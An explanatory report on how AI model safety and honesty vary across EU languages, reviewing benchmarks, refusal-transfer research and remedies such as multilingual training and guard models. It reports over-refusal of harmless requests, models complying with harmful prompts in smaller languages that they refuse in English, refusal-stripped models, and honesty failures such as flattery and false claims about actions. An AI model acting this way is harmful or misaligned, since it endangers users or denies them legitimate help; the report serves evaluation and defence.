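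Official language support was a poor guide to which models refused less in some languages than in others. At the time, OpenAI and Google listed every official EU language except Irish and Maltese as supported in ChatGPT and Gemini, while Anthropic named only French, German and Portuguese as languages other than English in which Claude was especially good. Yet refusal differed clearly between languages for GPT-4o but not for Claude.

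### What 100 prompts per language can detect

The test found no significant gap for Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Gemini 1.5 Pro, but it was quite possibly too small to detect one. Both models gave harmful answers to only about 1% of the prompts, which left very few failures to compare. A rough 95% confidence interval for Claude's odds ratio runs from 0.8 to 2.0, so Claude could have had the same relative trend as GPT-4o without the test detecting it.

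The result for Llama 3.1 405B is more informative because the model failed more often. Its interval runs from about 0.7 to 1.1, which excludes a trend as steep as GPT-4o's. Llama's failures were not concentrated in the smaller languages, although it was not the safest of the five models.

Comparisons between two languages are much less precise than the overall trend, which is based on 2,400 answers per model. If a model gives harmful answers to five of 100 harmful prompts, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6% to 11%. If the true rate in English were 5%, the rate in Estonian would have to be about 17% for a test with 100 prompts in each language to have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference. Even zero harmful answers out of 100 is compatible with a true rate of around 3%. The study can therefore show that a model tends to do worse in smaller languages, but it cannot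 reliably rank Estonian against Latvian or certify that the model is safe in either.

Kanepajs and colleagues ran the same regressions on the harmless prompts, with refusal as the outcome. None of the five slopes was significant after adjustment. They ranged from −0.04 for Mistral Large 2 (adjusted p = 0.133) to +0.03 for GPT-4o and Llama.

This null result is stronger than the one for Claude's harmful answers because the models refused between roughly 37% and 89% of the harmless prompts, which left plenty of refusals to analyse. The intervals are also narrow enough to rule out a change of more than about a fifth in the odds of over-refusal for each tenfold drop in web text. GPT-4o and Mistral Large 2 therefore became less safe in smaller languages without refusing noticeably fewer harmless requests, which makes a general drop in refusals unlikely.

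### Five languages in depth

In *LLMs Lost in Translation* (2024), Friedrich, Tedeschi and colleagues tested fewer languages with many more prompts. Their benchmark, M-ALERT, has about 15,000 prompts in each of English, French, German, Italian and Spanish. Each prompt falls into one of 32 categories, such as tax crime, kidnapping or hatred of a religious group. The latest version of the paper reports results for 39 models.

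The prompts come from ALERT, an English benchmark. Three systems translated each prompt, and the researchers kept the version with the highest score on an automatic measure of translation quality. Human reviewers gave a sample of the translations an average score of 0.95 out of 1. Llama Guard 3, a guard model from Meta, then labelled each model's answers as safe or unsafe.

The table gives the overall share of unsafe answers for five of the models.

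| Model | English | German | Spanish | French | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 2.2% | 2.6% | 4.1% | 3.2% | 4.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.8% | 1.0% | 0.9% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| QwQ 32B | 2.4% | 2.9% | 2.2% | 1.7% | 1.9% |
| Mistral Small | 6.5% | 4.3% | 3.1% | 3.2% | 3.3% |
| Aya 23 8B | 31.2% | 33.4% | 35.6% | 32.7% | 36.6% |

With this many prompts, chance can explain differences of only a few tenths of a point, so most of the gaps in the table are real differences on these prompts. They are also fairly small, the largest being 5.4 points between Italian and English for Cohere's Aya 23. The choice of model matters far more than the choice of language, since Aya 23 gave unsafe answers in Italian about 30 times as often as Llama 3.1 did.

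English is not consistently the safest language. Llama 3.1 and Mistral Small both gave unsafe answers at a higher rate in English than in any of the other four languages. Most of the difference for Llama 3.1 comes from propaganda prompts, where it gave unsafe answers to 45% in English but only 3% in German. Because the overall rate is a plain average of the 32 category rates, propaganda alone accounts for 1.4 of the 2.8 percentage points in Llama 3.1's English rate.

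In one example the researchers give from this category, Llama 3.1 refused to write a fake news article about Donald Trump when asked in German. When asked in English, it wrote a spoof in which Trump declares himself the greatest burger connoisseur of all time. Many people would not call the English answer dangerous, so a measured gap between languages can reflect how strictly a benchmark defines harm.

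### Failures in one category and one language

Averages over 32 categories can hide large failures. The next table lists some of the widest differences within a single category.

| Model | Category | Lowest unsafe rate | Highest unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Tax crime | English, 0% | Italian, 32% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Propaganda | Spanish, 2% | English, 45% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Kidnapping | French, 0% | Spanish, 13% |
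| Aya Expanse 32B | Privacy | German and Spanish, 3% | Italian, 22% |
| Command R 32B | Kidnapping | English, 9% | Spanish, 40% |

The first row is the most convincing example of a real language gap. Llama 3 refused every English prompt about tax crime but answered almost a third of the Italian ones unsafely. For example, when the user asked how to claim a tax deduction without being entitled to it or getting caught, the model refused in English but complied in Italian. Llama 3.1, QwQ, Mistral Small, Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o all had unsafe rates below 2% on the same Italian prompts, which suggests that the gap was not caused by a bad translation that made the prompts harmless or confusing.

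The kidnapping results are harder to interpret. Llama 3.1, QwQ, Aya 23 and Command R come from three different developers, but all four had their two worst kidnapping scores in Spanish and Italian. The models may share a weakness, or the Spanish and Italian prompts may be harder to recognise as harmful. The shared pattern is a reason to check the prompts before attributing the scores to a flaw in any one model.

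Propaganda and cannabis had high unsafe rates in nearly every model and language. Cannabis is legal in some places, so a provider could reasonably exclude it from a test of universal harms. Friedrich and colleagues calculated that leaving out both categories would raise the models' overall safety scores by around two points. Leaving out hate speech, which most models handle well, would lower the scores by more than two points. A language's overall rate depends partly on the mix of topics, so two providers testing the same model could report different rates.

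The researchers also counted how often a model's answers to the same prompt got the same label in all five languages. This happened for 95% of prompts with GPT-4o, 89% with QwQ and 45% with Aya 23. About 98% of QwQ's answers in each language were safe, but its failures were mostly on different prompts in different languages, so switching languages would occasionally turn a safe answer into an unsafe one.

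Friedrich and colleagues generated the answers by random sampling, so even two runs of the same English prompts would not match perfectly. How closely two such runs match would be a fairer baseline than 100%, the figure they suggest one might expect because a model has no obvious reason to treat the same request differently in different languages.

M-ALERT is precise but covers only five languages. All are high-resource, and the researchers chose them partly because good translation systems and judges were available. It therefore cannot confirm or refute the trend that Kanepajs and colleagues found, which depended mainly on Irish and Maltese.

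### Which languages the benchmarks cover

Few safety benchmarks cover the smaller EU languages. The table compares M-ALERT and the 24-language study with five other multilingual sets. XSafety, MultiJail and the Aya red-teaming set consist mainly of harmful requests, as does the test set of RefusEU, the 2026 dataset of refusals. PolygloToxicityPrompts tests whether a model continues web text with toxic language, not whether it refuses a request.

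| Benchmark | Official EU languages covered | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Kanepajs and colleagues | All | 24 |
| RefusEU | Includes English, German and Slovenian | 12 |
| PolygloToxicityPrompts | Czech, Dutch, English, French, German, Italian, Polish, Portuguese, Spanish, Swedish | 10 |
| M-ALERT | English, French, German, Italian, Spanish | 5 |
| XSafety | English, French, German, Spanish | 4 |
| Aya red-teaming set | English, French, Spanish | 3 |
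| MultiJail | English, Italian | 2 |

Excluding the first two rows, the benchmarks cover the nine high-resource EU languages and Swedish. LinguaSafe, another multilingual benchmark, adds Hungarian. Kanepajs and colleagues published the code for their 24-language test but withheld the translated prompts, because they did not want other developers' models to learn from harmful text in small languages. A provider would have to translate the prompts again to repeat the test.

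A review by Krasnodębska and colleagues shows that this pattern extends across the field. They searched the literature up to mid-2025, read 68 studies in full and kept 43. Datasets covering a single language were the most common. Few covered more than about a dozen languages, and only one covered exactly 24.

The datasets covered 111 languages in total, but very unevenly. After English, the most common were Chinese (22 datasets), French (19) and Italian (18). Spanish, German and Portuguese were the only other official EU languages in the top ten. Researchers working on multilingual safety often choose languages with many speakers worldwide, which is sensible for their purposes but leaves out most official EU languages.

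The gaps also differ between language families. About 85% of the datasets included at least one Indo-European language, the family to which most official EU languages belong. Fewer than 11% included a Uralic language, the family of Finnish, Estonian and Hungarian. Afro-Asiatic languages appeared in 41%, but this does not show that Maltese is well covered, because the family also includes Arabic, one of the ten most common languages in the review.

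These counts exclude English-only datasets, which make up most of the field. Only a small part of safety research therefore covers other languages, and little of that work covers languages such as Latvian.

The review reports, citing nine studies, that models are typically safer in English than in other languages. M-ALERT shows that this does not hold for every model, at least among large European languages. The findings are compatible because many of the reviewed studies include languages such as Bengali or Swahili, for which models had much less training data than for Italian. The review's general conclusion is therefore a poor basis for predicting a gap in, say, Dutch.

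The review also found that only 30% of the datasets clearly stated that they included adversarial prompts, which are written to get around a model's safeguards. The difference in refusal between languages on plain requests may be smaller or larger than the difference an attacker would find.

### What providers publish

Providers report their own safety tests in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model, but a card may not cover safety by language. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which share the same underlying model, has no section on it. The card runs to more than 200 pages and has separate sections on harmful requests, child safety, suicide and self-harm, and election integrity. Its section on multilingual performance reports two tests of knowledge and understanding, GMMLU and MILU, the second of which is for Indian languages.

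The card states that output quality "varies by language", but its summary gives only overall refusal results. According to that summary, the model rarely refused harmless requests, but responded badly to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. These results don't show whether the decline was larger or smaller in Finnish, for example, than in English.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content*, which the AI Act requires, describes the training data as having "strong English coverage and substantial representation across EU official languages". This meets the template's request for linguistic characteristics but gives no figure for any language, so "substantial" could mean very different amounts in Polish and Irish.

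OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* evaluates a guard model's multilingual performance with MMMLU, a professionally translated knowledge exam. The test covered 14 languages, five of which are official EU languages (French, German, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish). The guard model did as well as the general-purpose models from which OpenAI built it. This is useful evidence that it still understands these languages, but the exam did not test whether it can recognise harmful requests in them, which is what a guard model is for.

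In 2024, Meta compared Llama 3.1 405B with competing models in eight languages and reported how often the models broke safety rules and how often they refused harmless requests. Kanepajs and colleagues cite this work as a precedent and recommend that the EU require providers of systemic-risk models to report the models' vulnerability in all languages. It is unclear whether any provider publishes refusal rates for all 24 official EU languages.

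A lack of reported results for a language is not evidence that a model is either safe or unsafe in it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) makes a similar point about the company's alignment tests, where an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". Languages that the provider has not tested are among those settings.

### Have the gaps shrunk in the strongest models?

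There is good reason to expect smaller gaps today, because the best models understand small languages much better than they did in 2024. In the dialogue games of Hakimov and colleagues, GPT-5.4 scored about the same in Maltese as in English, and the amount of web text in a language no longer predicted the two commercial models' results. A model that understands Maltese well should be better at recognising harmful requests in Maltese.

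However, better understanding can increase the harm, because a model that reads Irish fluently can give a useful answer to a harmful request that a weaker model would have misread. Whether it gives harmful answers less often depends on whether it has also become better at refusing, which the dialogue games did not measure.

Between Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, the unsafe rate on M-ALERT fell from 4.5% to 1.2% in Italian and from 4.1% to 0.9% in Spanish, while the English rate rose slightly. The Italian rate went from 2.3 points above the English rate to 1.6 points below it. Developers can evidently close gaps of this size in widely spoken languages within one model generation. But an improvement in Italian does not guarantee one in a smaller language. RefusEU found that the 70B version of Llama 3.1 still gave harmful answers more than twice as often in Slovenian as in English.

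The size of the gap also depends on how it is measured. Suppose a new model gives harmful answers to 0.5% of prompts in English and has the same slope as GPT-4o in 2024. Its rate in Maltese would be about 2%. The gap would have shrunk from more than nine percentage points to 1.5, but Maltese speakers would still face about four times the odds of a harmful answer, the same ratio as before. A regulator concerned with total harm would see progress, but one concerned with equal treatment might not.

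The gaps have probably narrowed in percentage points for the strongest models, at least in large languages such as Italian and Spanish. There is no good evidence that the same is true for Irish, Maltese or the Baltic languages. Repeating the 2024 test on current models would be a cheap first step, since the original cost $134.54 in fees for five models. But 100 prompts per language would be far too few to distinguish a true harmful-answer rate of 0.5% in English from one of 2% in Maltese, because they would produce on average two harmful answers in Maltese and fewer than one in English.

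## Why does safety training carry over to some languages better than others?

Training a model to refuse in one language also makes it refuse in others, because a multilingual model processes similar meanings in similar ways across languages. The effect is weaker in languages that the model handles poorly and in which it has trouble distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. In the RefusEU experiments, refusal training in English alone cut the harmful-answer rate of a large Llama model from 81% to almost zero in English, but only from 73% to 20% in Slovenian. A smaller Llama model behaved differently, so the results do not support a simple rule about which languages a provider should train in.

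### How a refusal crosses languages

A language model turns a prompt into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through dozens of layers. In the middle layers, a Slovak question and its English translation tend to produce similar activations, because a model that uses the same concept for many languages has to learn it only once. The last layers turn the result into words in a particular language.

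Refusal training teaches the model to refuse when those activations form a certain pattern, roughly "this person wants help to hurt someone". If the Slovak question produces the same pattern, the model can refuse it without having seen a Slovak refusal in training. If the model captures only part of a Latvian question's meaning, the pattern is weak and the model may not refuse, even though it may have captured enough to write a harmful answer.

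*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this account in 14 languages, seven of them official in the EU. The difference between a model's activations on harmful and harmless prompts was nearly the same in every language. Strengthening the refusal signal measured in English also reduced harmful answers in the other languages, and signals measured in German and Thai worked about as well.

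However, the models separated harmful from harmless prompts less clearly outside English. On a scale where 1 means two perfectly distinct groups, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.50 in English and 0.22 in German, while Google's Gemma 2 9B scored 0.31 and 0.29. These scores are only a rough guide to safety. Llama scored higher in Yoruba, a West African language, than in German (0.32 against 0.22), yet it complied with 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German.

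Yoruba was the only language in that study with very little data. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) tested three more on Qwen2.5 14B. The model complied with 5% of harmful requests in English, 25% in Belarusian, 88% in Bashkir and 92% in Tajik. Strengthening the English refusal signal reduced compliance to 1% in Belarusian, but only to just over 40% in Bashkir and Tajik. Safety training therefore carries over to different degrees, and Belarusian, a Slavic language with a modest amount of data, is probably a better guide to the smaller EU languages than Tajik.

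Poor comprehension may not be the whole explanation. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports that in four African languages, harmful prompts mostly kept less than 10% of the English refusal signal. It attributes this to models encoding the concepts without connecting them to refusal, because literal and culturally adapted translations of a prompt produced almost identical activations. That result shows that the model treats the two versions alike, but not that it understands either. The distinction matters to a provider because a model that cannot read Latvian needs more Latvian text of any kind, whereas one that reads Latvian but does not refuse in it needs safety training.

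*Who Transfers Safety?* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) found that under 0.3% of neurons in two 8B models account for much of the carry-over of refusal between languages. These neurons respond to harmful requests both in English and in another language, and the models are less safe in languages that share fewer of them with English. Disabling them raised harmful-answer rates outside English by 6 to 12 percentage points, while disabling the same number of random neurons changed the rates by at most 1.4 points.

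Models also differ in how close together they store safety information and information about which language is in use. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (Upadhyaya and Sikdar, 2026) studied eight languages, including German, and found that the two are close together in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B but largely separate in Gemma 2 9B. Where they are close together, changing the model's safety behaviour can also change the language it answers in. Something similar happened in RefusEU.

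### The RefusEU baselines

Krasnodębska and colleagues first tested two ordinary versions of Llama 3.1, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, on 1,400 harmful prompts in each of 12 EU languages.

| Test language | Llama 8B, harmful answers | Llama 70B, harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.60% | 3.29% |
| German | 0.65% | 0.36% |
| French | 1.55% | 0.93% |
| Italian | 2.85% | 2.29% |
| Spanish | 2.90% | 1.00% |
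| Portuguese | 3.55% | 1.79% |
| Polish | 2.25% | 3.29% |
| Slovak | 12.15% | 2.43% |
| Czech | 12.95% | 2.79% |
| Lithuanian | 15.40% | 4.93% |
| Slovenian | 33.65% | 7.43% |
| Latvian | 34.55% | 5.64% |

The 8B model gave harmful answers to more than a third of the Latvian prompts but fewer than one in 100 English ones. The 70B model's safety varied much less between languages, as expected if better comprehension helps refusal to transfer, but it was less safe than the 8B model in English. Some of these figures are uncertain. A second set of results in the same paper puts the 8B model at 13.21% in Polish and 21.11% in Czech, though its Latvian figure matches.

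### Removing refusals and training them back in

Ordinary models have already had safety training of unknown content, so it is hard to tell what further training adds. The researchers therefore started from publicly available versions of the two models that other developers had modified to remove refusals. Averaged over the 12 languages, the 8B version gave harmful answers to 59% of the prompts and the 70B version to 68%.

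They then restored the refusals with direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that trains on pairs of chosen and rejected answers. For a prompt x with a chosen answer c and a rejected answer r, training lowers this quantity:

Loss = −ln σ( β × [ ln(π(c|x) ÷ π₀(c|x)) − ln(π(r|x) ÷ π₀(r|x)) ] )

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, and π₀ is the same probability under the starting model. The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β, which was 0.1, sets how strongly the loss reacts to a change. At the start, both ratios equal 1 and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. The loss falls as the refusal becomes more likely relative to the harmful answer. The formula has no term for harm or language, so when every chosen answer is an English refusal, the training directly rewards refusing in English.

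A researcher checked English machine translations of 100 pairs in each language and found that every chosen answer was a safe refusal. The rejected answers were less consistent. In Polish, 96 of the 100 were dangerous, but in German only 57 were.

The study compared four training mixes. "Western" below means English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese, and "eastern" means Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

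| Training mix | Pairs | 8B harmful, western | 8B harmful, eastern | 8B harmful, all 12 | 70B harmful, western | 70B harmful, eastern | 70B harmful, all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced, all 12 languages | 34,668 | 1.06% | 5.98% | 3.52% | 0.17% | 0.77% | 0.47% |
| Western languages only | 17,334 | 2.56% | 3.85% | 3.20% | 0.59% | 5.18% | 2.89% |
| English only | 2,889 | 1.76% | 3.29% | 2.52% | 1.17% | 9.06% | 5.12% |
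| All except English | 31,779 | 1.36% | 2.89% | 2.13% | 1.17% | 2.86% | 2.01% |

### Is balanced training best?

The paper's text describes balanced training as the best option for both models, as does the project page of NASK, the Polish research institute where two of the three authors work. The results support this only for the 70B model. For the 8B model, balanced training has the highest average rate of the four mixes, and training on everything except English has the lowest.

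The test used 16,800 prompts, so chance in the choice of prompts is unlikely to explain the one-point difference between balanced and English-only training. But the paper gives only one result per training mix, and repeating the training could shift the averages by an unknown amount. The results therefore don't justify concluding that English-only training is better for small models, any more than they justify the headline claim.

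For the 70B model, English-only training was clearly less effective than balanced training. The harmful-answer rate after English-only training was 19.80% in Slovenian and 13.54% in Slovak, compared with 1.47% and 0.71% after balanced training. But the balanced mix also has 12 times as many pairs, so part of its advantage may come from more training, regardless of language.

The results for the western mix suggest that quantity or variety plays some role. The mix contains no eastern language but has six times as many pairs as the English one, and it lowered the 70B model's eastern average from 9.06% to 5.18%. Adding the eastern languages lowered it much further, to 0.77%. The study does not include a run with 2,889 pairs spread over all 12 languages, about 240 in each, which would have separated the effect of language from that of the number of pairs.

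### Training in one language at a time

The researchers also trained the 8B model on each language separately, using the same number of pairs each time so that dataset size would not affect the comparison. The table shows their results, and its third column gives the average for the 11 languages that were not in the training data.

| Training language | Harmful answers in that language | Average in the other 11 | Highest rate in another language |
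|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.94% | 2.7% | Latvian, 6.16% |
| French | 1.14% | 3.7% | Italian, 13.36% |
| German | 1.21% | 6.2% | Latvian, 16.32% |
| Polish | 3.43% | 8.6% | Latvian, 19.64% |
| Czech | 1.24% | 8.9% | Latvian, 18.82% |
| Spanish | 0.79% | 8.9% | Latvian, 23.75% |
| Italian | 4.71% | 11.4% | Latvian, 25.75% |
| Slovenian | 1.57% | 11.6% | Latvian, 18.86% |
| Slovak | 5.00% | 11.7% | English, 17.64% |
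| Portuguese | 4.86% | 12.1% | Latvian, 26.07% |
| Lithuanian | 4.96% | 16.0% | English, 26.57% |
| Latvian | 8.07% | 22.0% | English, 35.00% |

Refusal training in English or French transferred to other languages better than training in Latvian or Lithuanian did. English training produced fewer harmful answers in Latvian (6.16%) than Latvian training did (8.07%), and it also outperformed training in the language itself for six other languages. The model may recognise harm better in English and French, so that training in them changes a pattern many languages share. This seems likelier than a difference in the quality of the training pairs, since the check of 100 examples found 63 dangerous rejected answers in both Latvian and French.

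Krasnodębska and colleagues also conclude that safety transfers better between related languages. Outside the training language itself, Spanish training worked best in Portuguese (1.93%), Portuguese training in Spanish (2.07%), and Czech training in Polish. But relatedness matters less than the strength of the training language. The model was safer in Czech after training in German (2.61%) than after training in Slovak (4.61%), Czech's closest relative. Latvian training left an 18.04% rate in Lithuanian, the only other Baltic language. A provider therefore could not skip tests in Slovak just because its model did well in Czech.

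### Refusing in the wrong language

Before retraining, the 8B model replied in the user's language about 91% of the time. This fell to about 68% after either balanced or English-only training. In the eastern languages, English-only training caused the larger drop, leaving about half of the answers in the user's language, and 23% in Slovak. The 70B model stayed close to 100% in almost every case, apart from Italian after balanced training (86%).

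The small model may be safer partly because it sometimes answers in a different language from the user's. In the western languages, it answered in the user's language 67% of the time after balanced training, 76% after training without English, 87% after training with English only and 92% after training with the western mix. Its harmful-answer rate rises in the same order. Four results are too few to prove a connection, and switching languages does not guarantee a refusal. After Latvian training, the model answered only 16% of Slovak prompts in Slovak but still gave harmful answers to 18% of them.

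The extreme case is OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which writes its refusals almost entirely in English. It gave harmful answers to no more than 1.9% of the prompts in any of the 12 languages, the best result among the open models in the study. But it answered in the user's language for only 1% of German prompts, 5% of French prompts and 24% of Czech prompts, and Czech had the highest share of any language other than English.

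*How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) found that gpt-oss-20b is also overcautious, refusing 32% of requests labelled harmless on one multilingual test and 45% on another. The true rates are probably lower, because these requests closely resemble harmful ones and human experts agreed with the label only 65% of the time.

RefusEU has no test of over-refusal, although training only on refusals could well cause it. Neuwinger and colleagues tested a public RefusEU version of Llama 8B on MultiJail, a multilingual set of harmful requests. The model gave harmful answers to almost none of them, even in Bengali and Swahili. This could mean that refusal transferred extremely well, or that the model now refuses nearly everything.

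### Remedy 1: safety data in many languages

Neuwinger and colleagues built a much larger training set, MSafeTemp, in 44 languages. They took English prompts, replaced the harmful details with blanks, translated the rest, and filled the blanks with either harmful or harmless details. The set therefore contained pairs of near-identical requests, one to refuse and one to answer. They trained models first on example answers and then with DPO. For Apertus, a Swiss open model, about nine in ten of the DPO pairs rewarded answering a harmless request.

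The table shows each model before and after both stages. The first two measures are averages over 59 languages other than English, and the third is the score on a set of school maths problems.

| Model | Harmful answers | Over-refusal | Maths score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.3% → 1.4% | 10.3% → 6.3% | 63.3 → 51.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9% → 2.0% | 4.5% → 5.3% | 84.0 → 68.5 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 21.5% → 2.9% | 2.7% → 19.8% | 83.0 → 76.2 |

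All three models became much safer, but the side effects varied. Olmo refused seven times as many harmless requests as before. Llama's over-refusal barely changed on this test, but it rose from 4.6% to 24.8% on OR-Bench, the English over-refusal set. The researchers judged about a fifth of the OR-Bench prompts to be truly harmful, which may explain part of that rise. They suspect the drop in maths performance comes partly from the general examples they mixed in, so a provider with better data might avoid some of it.

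The training set includes every official EU language except Irish and Maltese, which were held out for testing. After training, Llama's harmful-answer rate fell from 4.6% to 0.6% in Irish and from 8.4% to 1.5% in Maltese. Across all 16 languages missing from the training data, it fell from 16.0% to 2.1%, almost the same as in the languages included. A provider may therefore not need safety data in every language, but the training data covered dozens of varied languages, so this is weak evidence about transfer from English alone. Gaps also remained among the training languages, where Llama's rate was 4.3% in Estonian and 1.0% in German.

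Some methods use less compute by changing only a small part of the model. Zhang and colleagues trained only the neurons that support English refusals, under 0.6% of all parameters, using English prompts paired with translations. They report better safety in the other languages with little loss of general ability. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) describes a similar method that kept over-refusal close to its original level, but the method needed some text in the target language to make the transfer stable.

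Later training can undo these gains. Companies often fine-tune a model on harmless examples for a particular job, such as customer service. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that this can make a model up to four times as likely to comply with adversarial prompts, and that the effect depends on the languages used for fine-tuning and testing. A company that tests only in English after fine-tuning could miss a decline in safety in other languages.

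### Remedy 2: translating through English

A provider can also translate the user's question into English, let the model answer in English, and translate the answer back. This is appealing for a model like Llama 8B, which is much safer in English than in Latvian.

Krasnodębska and colleagues tried this with EuroLLM-9B as the translator, on 50 everyday tasks per language, such as rephrasing a text or writing a polite request. An AI judge scored the fluency and correctness of the answers. In the eastern languages, the 8B models did better through translation than when answering directly. The 70B models benefited little. The test did not include harmful requests, so it is still unknown whether the method makes a model safer.

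The full English safety may not carry over. A translator may soften a threatening phrase or miss a slang word for a drug, and the model would then receive a question that looks innocent. Translation can also harm ordinary users, because each message needs two translations and each can introduce an error. A wrong unit in the answer to the Lithuanian parent who asks about paracetamol could matter more than clumsy grammar.

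### Remedy 3: guard models as filters

The last remedy leaves the main model unchanged and uses a guard model to block harmful requests or answers. This adds little delay, as the guard in *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) took about 33 milliseconds per text on average.

However, guard models can be weaker outside English, just like the models they protect. According to *PL-Guard* (2025), a benchmark for Polish, Meta's Llama Guard supports eight languages, six of them official in the EU. *SingGuard* (2026) tested Llama Guard 3 on two multilingual sets of prompts. About 95% of the prompts that Llama Guard 3 flagged were harmful, but it caught only 58% of the harmful prompts in one set and 29% in the other.

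Newer guards are better. The one in *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) was tested on 29,053 answers in 17 languages and missed 360 harmful ones, about 7% of all the harmful answers. Its results in European languages were close to those in English, but it missed 22% of harmful answers in Hindi. The 17 languages include Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Arabic, Thai and Hindi, so the test covered at most 11 of the EU's 24 official languages.

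A rough calculation shows how much the guard's quality matters. Suppose Llama 8B gives harmful answers to 34.55% of harmful Latvian requests. A guard that missed 7% of those answers would reduce the rate to about 2.4% of requests, while one that missed 42%, like Llama Guard 3 on its better set, would reduce it only to 14.5%. Both figures assume that the guard's mistakes are independent of the model's. If both are weak in Latvian, they may fail on the same requests, and more harmful answers would get through.

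Guard models reduce helpfulness when they block harmless answers. The HaloGuard model wrongly flagged about 6% of harmless answers (1,482). If one answer in 1,000 were harmful in real use and the guard made errors at the same rates, it would stop about 93 harmful answers in every 100,000 and block about 6,100 harmless ones. Everyday answers are probably easier to classify than those in a benchmark, so the real false alarm rate should be lower. On sensitive subjects, however, the rate can be much higher. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) tested a small guard model on hate speech and found that in ten languages it flagged 40 to 50% of the harmless comparison texts. It also flagged about 65% of the replies that argued against hate.

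## Do honesty and factual accuracy hold across EU languages?

Models tend to be less accurate outside English, but in the larger European languages the average difference is often only a few percentage points. In a 2026 medical test of 14 models, average accuracy was two to four points lower in German, Spanish and Portuguese than in English. There is little or no evidence for several smaller languages, such as Slovenian and Maltese, and hardly any on deception in languages other than English.

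### Why honesty needs its own tests

A tester can spot a refusal in Estonian from a rough translation, without knowing the subject, but a false statement looks just like a true one to someone who doesn't know the subject. If a model tells a tenant in Tallinn how much notice a landlord must give, only someone who knows Estonian tenancy law can tell whether the answer is right, and only someone who reads Estonian will notice a stray "not" that reverses its meaning.

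There are also several kinds of honesty failure, and each needs a different test.

| Failure | Example | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| Factual error | The model gives the wrong deadline for registering to vote | A reliable answer key |
| Invented content | It cites a court ruling that does not exist | A search of the court's records |
| Flattery | It drops a correct answer because the user objects | Its answers before and after the objection |
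| False claim about its own actions | It says it checked the electoral commission's website but ran no search | A log of what it did |
| Different answers by language | It gives one deadline in Finnish and another in Swedish | The same question in both languages |

Researchers usually call invented content "hallucination" and flattery "sycophancy". One answer can fail in more than one of these ways, but counting the failures separately helps because the remedies differ. A model that lacks a fact needs better data or a search tool, while one that gives up correct answers under pressure needs different training.

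### News answers in 14 languages

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC on one of the largest tests, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 shared questions, such as "Is Türkiye in the EU?". They asked them in 14 languages, 11 of them official in the EU, and rated 2,709 answers.

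The study found a significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sources were the most common weakness (31%), and 20% of the answers had significant problems with accuracy. Gemini had problems in 76% of its answers, compared with between 30% and 37% for the other three products.

The EBU study does not clearly compare languages, and the EBU warns that it was not designed to. The share of answers with significant accuracy problems ranged from 8% to 40% across broadcasters. Each broadcaster rated only about 120 answers, but chance alone would put most broadcasters' shares between roughly 13% and 27%, so it probably doesn't explain all of the variation. The rest could still come from stricter journalists rather than from language, or from the sources available, since each broadcaster asked the assistants to use its own reporting where possible. Comparing ARD and ZDF, two German broadcasters, would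 give some idea of how much ratings vary within one language.

The EBU's press release (2025) says the problem "is not tied to language, market or AI assistant". The study supports this in that it found problems in every language, but it does not show that they were equally common across languages.

One of the study's examples shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of language, because the product, the country and the requested source changed too. When Radio-Canada asked ChatGPT in French whether Trump was starting a trade war, ChatGPT answered that the main targets were Canada and Mexico. Perplexity named the European Union when the Belgian broadcaster VRT asked it the same question in Dutch.

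### Tests that vary the language

In *Fair Fact-Checking*, Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues (2026) gave eight open-weight models the same 1,500 claims in eight languages, including English, German, Polish and Portuguese. Half of the claims were true. Each model's score is the probability that it rates a random true claim as more credible than a random false one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

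All eight models scored higher in English than in the other languages, by 0.046 on average. The gap was much wider for some models, such as Mistral 7B, which scored 0.834 in English and 0.646 in Portuguese. Of the claims that a model judged correctly in English, it got an average of 15.7% wrong in another language. Some of these errors are due to chance, because a model that guesses right in English may guess wrong in Polish.

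The researchers also trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's activations whether a claim is true. It was often right when the model's own verdict was wrong, so a wrong answer in Polish does not prove that the model lacks the fact. They estimate that slightly more than half of the gap arises because the model represents the truth less well outside English, and the rest because it fails to use what it does represent. Adjusting the activations for each language closed 75% of the gap on average without retraining.

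Medical questions show a similar pattern. *HealMed* (2026) has 1,000 examples in each of nine languages, including four official EU languages (English, German, Portuguese and Spanish). Two medical experts checked every translation. On multiple-choice and similar questions, average accuracy across 14 models was 2.1 to 3.8 points lower in German, Spanish and Portuguese than in English, and 28.9 points lower in Zulu. The five commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, were the most accurate and had the smallest accuracy gaps between languages with more data and those with less.

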